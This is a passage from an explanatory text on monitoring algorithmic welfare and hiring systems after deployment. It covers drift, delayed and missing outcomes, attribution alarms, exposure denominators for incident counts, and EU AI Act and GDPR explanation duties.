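*Changes in the people assessed* are the easiest to detect, because the inputs are available immediately. If a city opens its benefits to students, the monitoring team can see within days that applicants are younger and have fewer assets. The team can also track the share of people flagged in each group and check recent cases where that share rises suddenly. The rise could mean that the model has got worse, but the new applicants may really make more mistakes.

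Delayed outcomes can make a failing system look good. Suppose a model flags 100 people in March. By May, investigators have closed 40 cases and found problems in 30, so 75% of the flags seem correct. But the cases closed first are likely to be the most obvious ones. If the other 60 yield only 20 more problems, the true figure is 50%. The team should group cases by the month of application and wait until nearly all of a month's cases are closed before comparing it with another month.

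*Missing outcomes* are those that are never observed. Hardly anyone checks the people the model did not flag, so their outcomes stay unknown, as with rejected job applicants. Investigating a random sample of them would reveal missed cases, but it would also subject some honest people to the burden Amsterdam wanted to reduce. A light review of the paperwork could keep that burden low. If a city retrains its model on recent investigations without such a sample, the training data will cover only the kinds of people the old model picked.

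Changes in how staff use the tool may not appear in the model's figures. Suppose the model wrongly flags 100 people every month. In the first month, officers notice 60 of these errors, and the other 40 people face a needless investigation. A year later, officers are busier and trust the model more, so they notice only 20. The false positive rate is unchanged, but needless investigations have doubled to 80. Amsterdam prepared written instructions and training to prevent this kind of over-reliance. To check whether such measures work, a team could occasionally give officers cases with known answers and record how many wrong flags they reject.

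#### Feature attributions as a warning sign

Attributions can help locate a change. Each month, the team calculates SHAP values for the new cases and averages the absolute value for each feature. Suppose the number of addresses on file normally shifts a person's score by an average of two points, and in June the average jumps to five. The city might have started recording temporary addresses, which makes people in shelters look suspicious. If another feature lowered scores in the same month, the average score would stay the same and only the attributions would show the problem.

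The comparison works only if the team keeps the same SHAP baseline. If the team resets the baseline to the latest applicants every month, it will soon include the shelter residents, and the alarm may weaken. Testing 15 features every month at the 5% level also produces about nine false alarms a year.

More seriously, attributions cannot detect a change in what the features mean. Suppose a new law lets recipients keep larger savings. If applicants' savings and the model stay the same, so do the attributions, but the model now flags people for savings they are allowed to have. Only outcomes, complaints or someone who knows about the new law would reveal this, so stable attributions are weak evidence that a system is still safe.

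### Why incident counts need an exposure

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn against using the logs, complaints and incident reports from monitoring to rank systems. Their example is self-driving cars. California required companies to report *disengagements*, interventions that interrupt automated driving during tests on public roads. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads can have fewer disengagements than one that tests in a crowded city centre, even if its software is worse. Federal crash reports are also a poor basis for comparison because they do not show how far each company's cars drove.

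Interpreting an incident count requires an *exposure*, the number of opportunities for an incident to happen. If one city reports 60 needless welfare investigations and another reports 30, the choice of exposure can determine which city has the higher rate.

| Measure | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Needless investigations | 60 | 30 |
| Per application | 60 of 10,000 (0.6%) | 30 of 2,000 (1.5%) |
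| Per person investigated | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |

The first city does better on the share of applicants who face a needless investigation, but worse on the share of investigations that are needless. Amsterdam faced the same choice of denominator when it chose between the false positive share and the false discovery rate.

Lin and colleagues describe a study that compared the crash rate of Waymo's cars, over 7.14 million miles without a human driver, with human benchmarks. Even with crashes counted per mile, the comparison is fair only if the human drivers faced similar roads and conditions. The distance is also too short to assess rare events such as deaths. To show with 95% confidence that deaths are rarer than one per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death.

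#### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an *evaluation contract* before they interpret operational data. The evaluator starts with the claim someone wants to make, then lists the assumptions that would have to be true for the data to support it. The right-hand column below applies the list to a claim that Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged fewer people than Rotterdam's.

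| Possible mismatch | What the contract specifies | For the two Dutch cities |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The capability in question, and why the recorded outcome represents it | What makes a flag wrong, and who decides |
| Exposure | The opportunities over which to count | All people scored, all people flagged, or all people with nothing to investigate |
| Domain | The people and conditions the claim covers | Amsterdam scored new applicants, Rotterdam existing recipients |
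| Capture | How events are recorded and classified | Whether each city kept a record of cases that staff cleared |
| Governance | Who has the data, who chose the comparison and how independent they are | Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests on its own records |

The comparison is invalid whatever the numbers are, because it crosses domains. For New York, the share of problems that get reported and recorded matters just as much. When three in four test calls about hiring tools fail to reach the right place, a low number of complaints reflects how the hotline handles calls rather than how the tools perform.

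The last row involves a conflict of interest, because the organisation that runs a system usually has the best records of its exposure and the most to gain from a good result. Lin and colleagues accept that rigorous evaluation is often impossible without that organisation, and recommend openness about methods, controlled access to data and independent replication. They also advise planning evaluations before launch, because an organisation can seldom reconstruct exposure data it never collected.

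The contract is a concept that Lin and colleagues have not tested on a real deployment. It does not specify how much evidence is enough, and a careless evaluator could fill in all five rows with plausible phrases. But it would have required readers of an impact ratio in New York to ask whose applicants the ratio described.

### Duties under European law

The EU's AI Act turns much of this good practice into law for *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists uses that qualify, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it, and Amsterdam would have been both.

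Providers must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. They must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent them. They must give deployers enough information to interpret the output, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after launch.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to oversee it. If they control the input data, they must make sure it suits the system's purpose. If they identify a risk, they must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also inform people when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them.

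*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares the Act's obligations with what explanation methods can offer, using a tool that helps hospitals decide which patients can leave intensive care. It concludes that these methods can support transparency and oversight but cannot satisfy the Act on their own. The paper also notes that the Act says little about the needs of the clinicians who use the predictions, and sets obligations without concrete technical requirements. For example, a provider has to look for bias, but the Act does not specify whether to use the false positive share or the false positive rate.

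Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, but they are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then.

#### The new dates

The EU postponed the duties partly because the standards were delayed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out the new timetable.

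| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| The same uses, if the system was on the market before that date | Only after a substantial modification |
| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

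The second row is a significant exception. A vendor that starts selling a résumé ranker in November 2027 could avoid these duties indefinitely by never substantially modifying it, but a competitor that starts selling the same software a month later could not. This also gives vendors a reason not to improve old systems. A city that already uses a welfare model has until August 2030 to comply, almost seven years after Amsterdam ended its pilot.

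The amendments make it easier to use sensitive data in fairness assessments. Data protection law restricts the use of *special category* data, such as ethnicity and health, which often prevents organisations from measuring bias. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. A new provision, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, still allows this where strictly necessary, and Orrick explains that the amendments extend the permission beyond those providers. Organisations must first consider synthetic or less sensitive data. If they use special category data, they must restrict access to it and delete it in good time. The permission creates no duty to look for bias, so an organisation outside the high-risk rules can still fail to check for it, as Rotterdam did.

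#### The right to an explanation

If a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, Article 86 of the Act lets people significantly affected by the decision ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because this right depends on the system being high-risk, it will probably have little effect before the other duties apply.

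The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient, and she wanted to know why.

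The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell her to what extent changes in her personal data would have led to a different result.

That is close to a counterfactual explanation. A bare list of SHAP values is harder to reconcile with the judgment, since it may not show whether a higher income would have helped. The judgment does not require the company to show how it treated other applicants, so a person who suspects discrimination still lacks the comparison she needs.

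The GDPR right is also narrower than Article 86, because it mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Amsterdam's applicants might well have fallen outside it, because several officials handled their files after the model had flagged them.

Companies often refuse to explain a score, saying that it would reveal trade secrets. The Court did not accept this as a general excuse. A company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.
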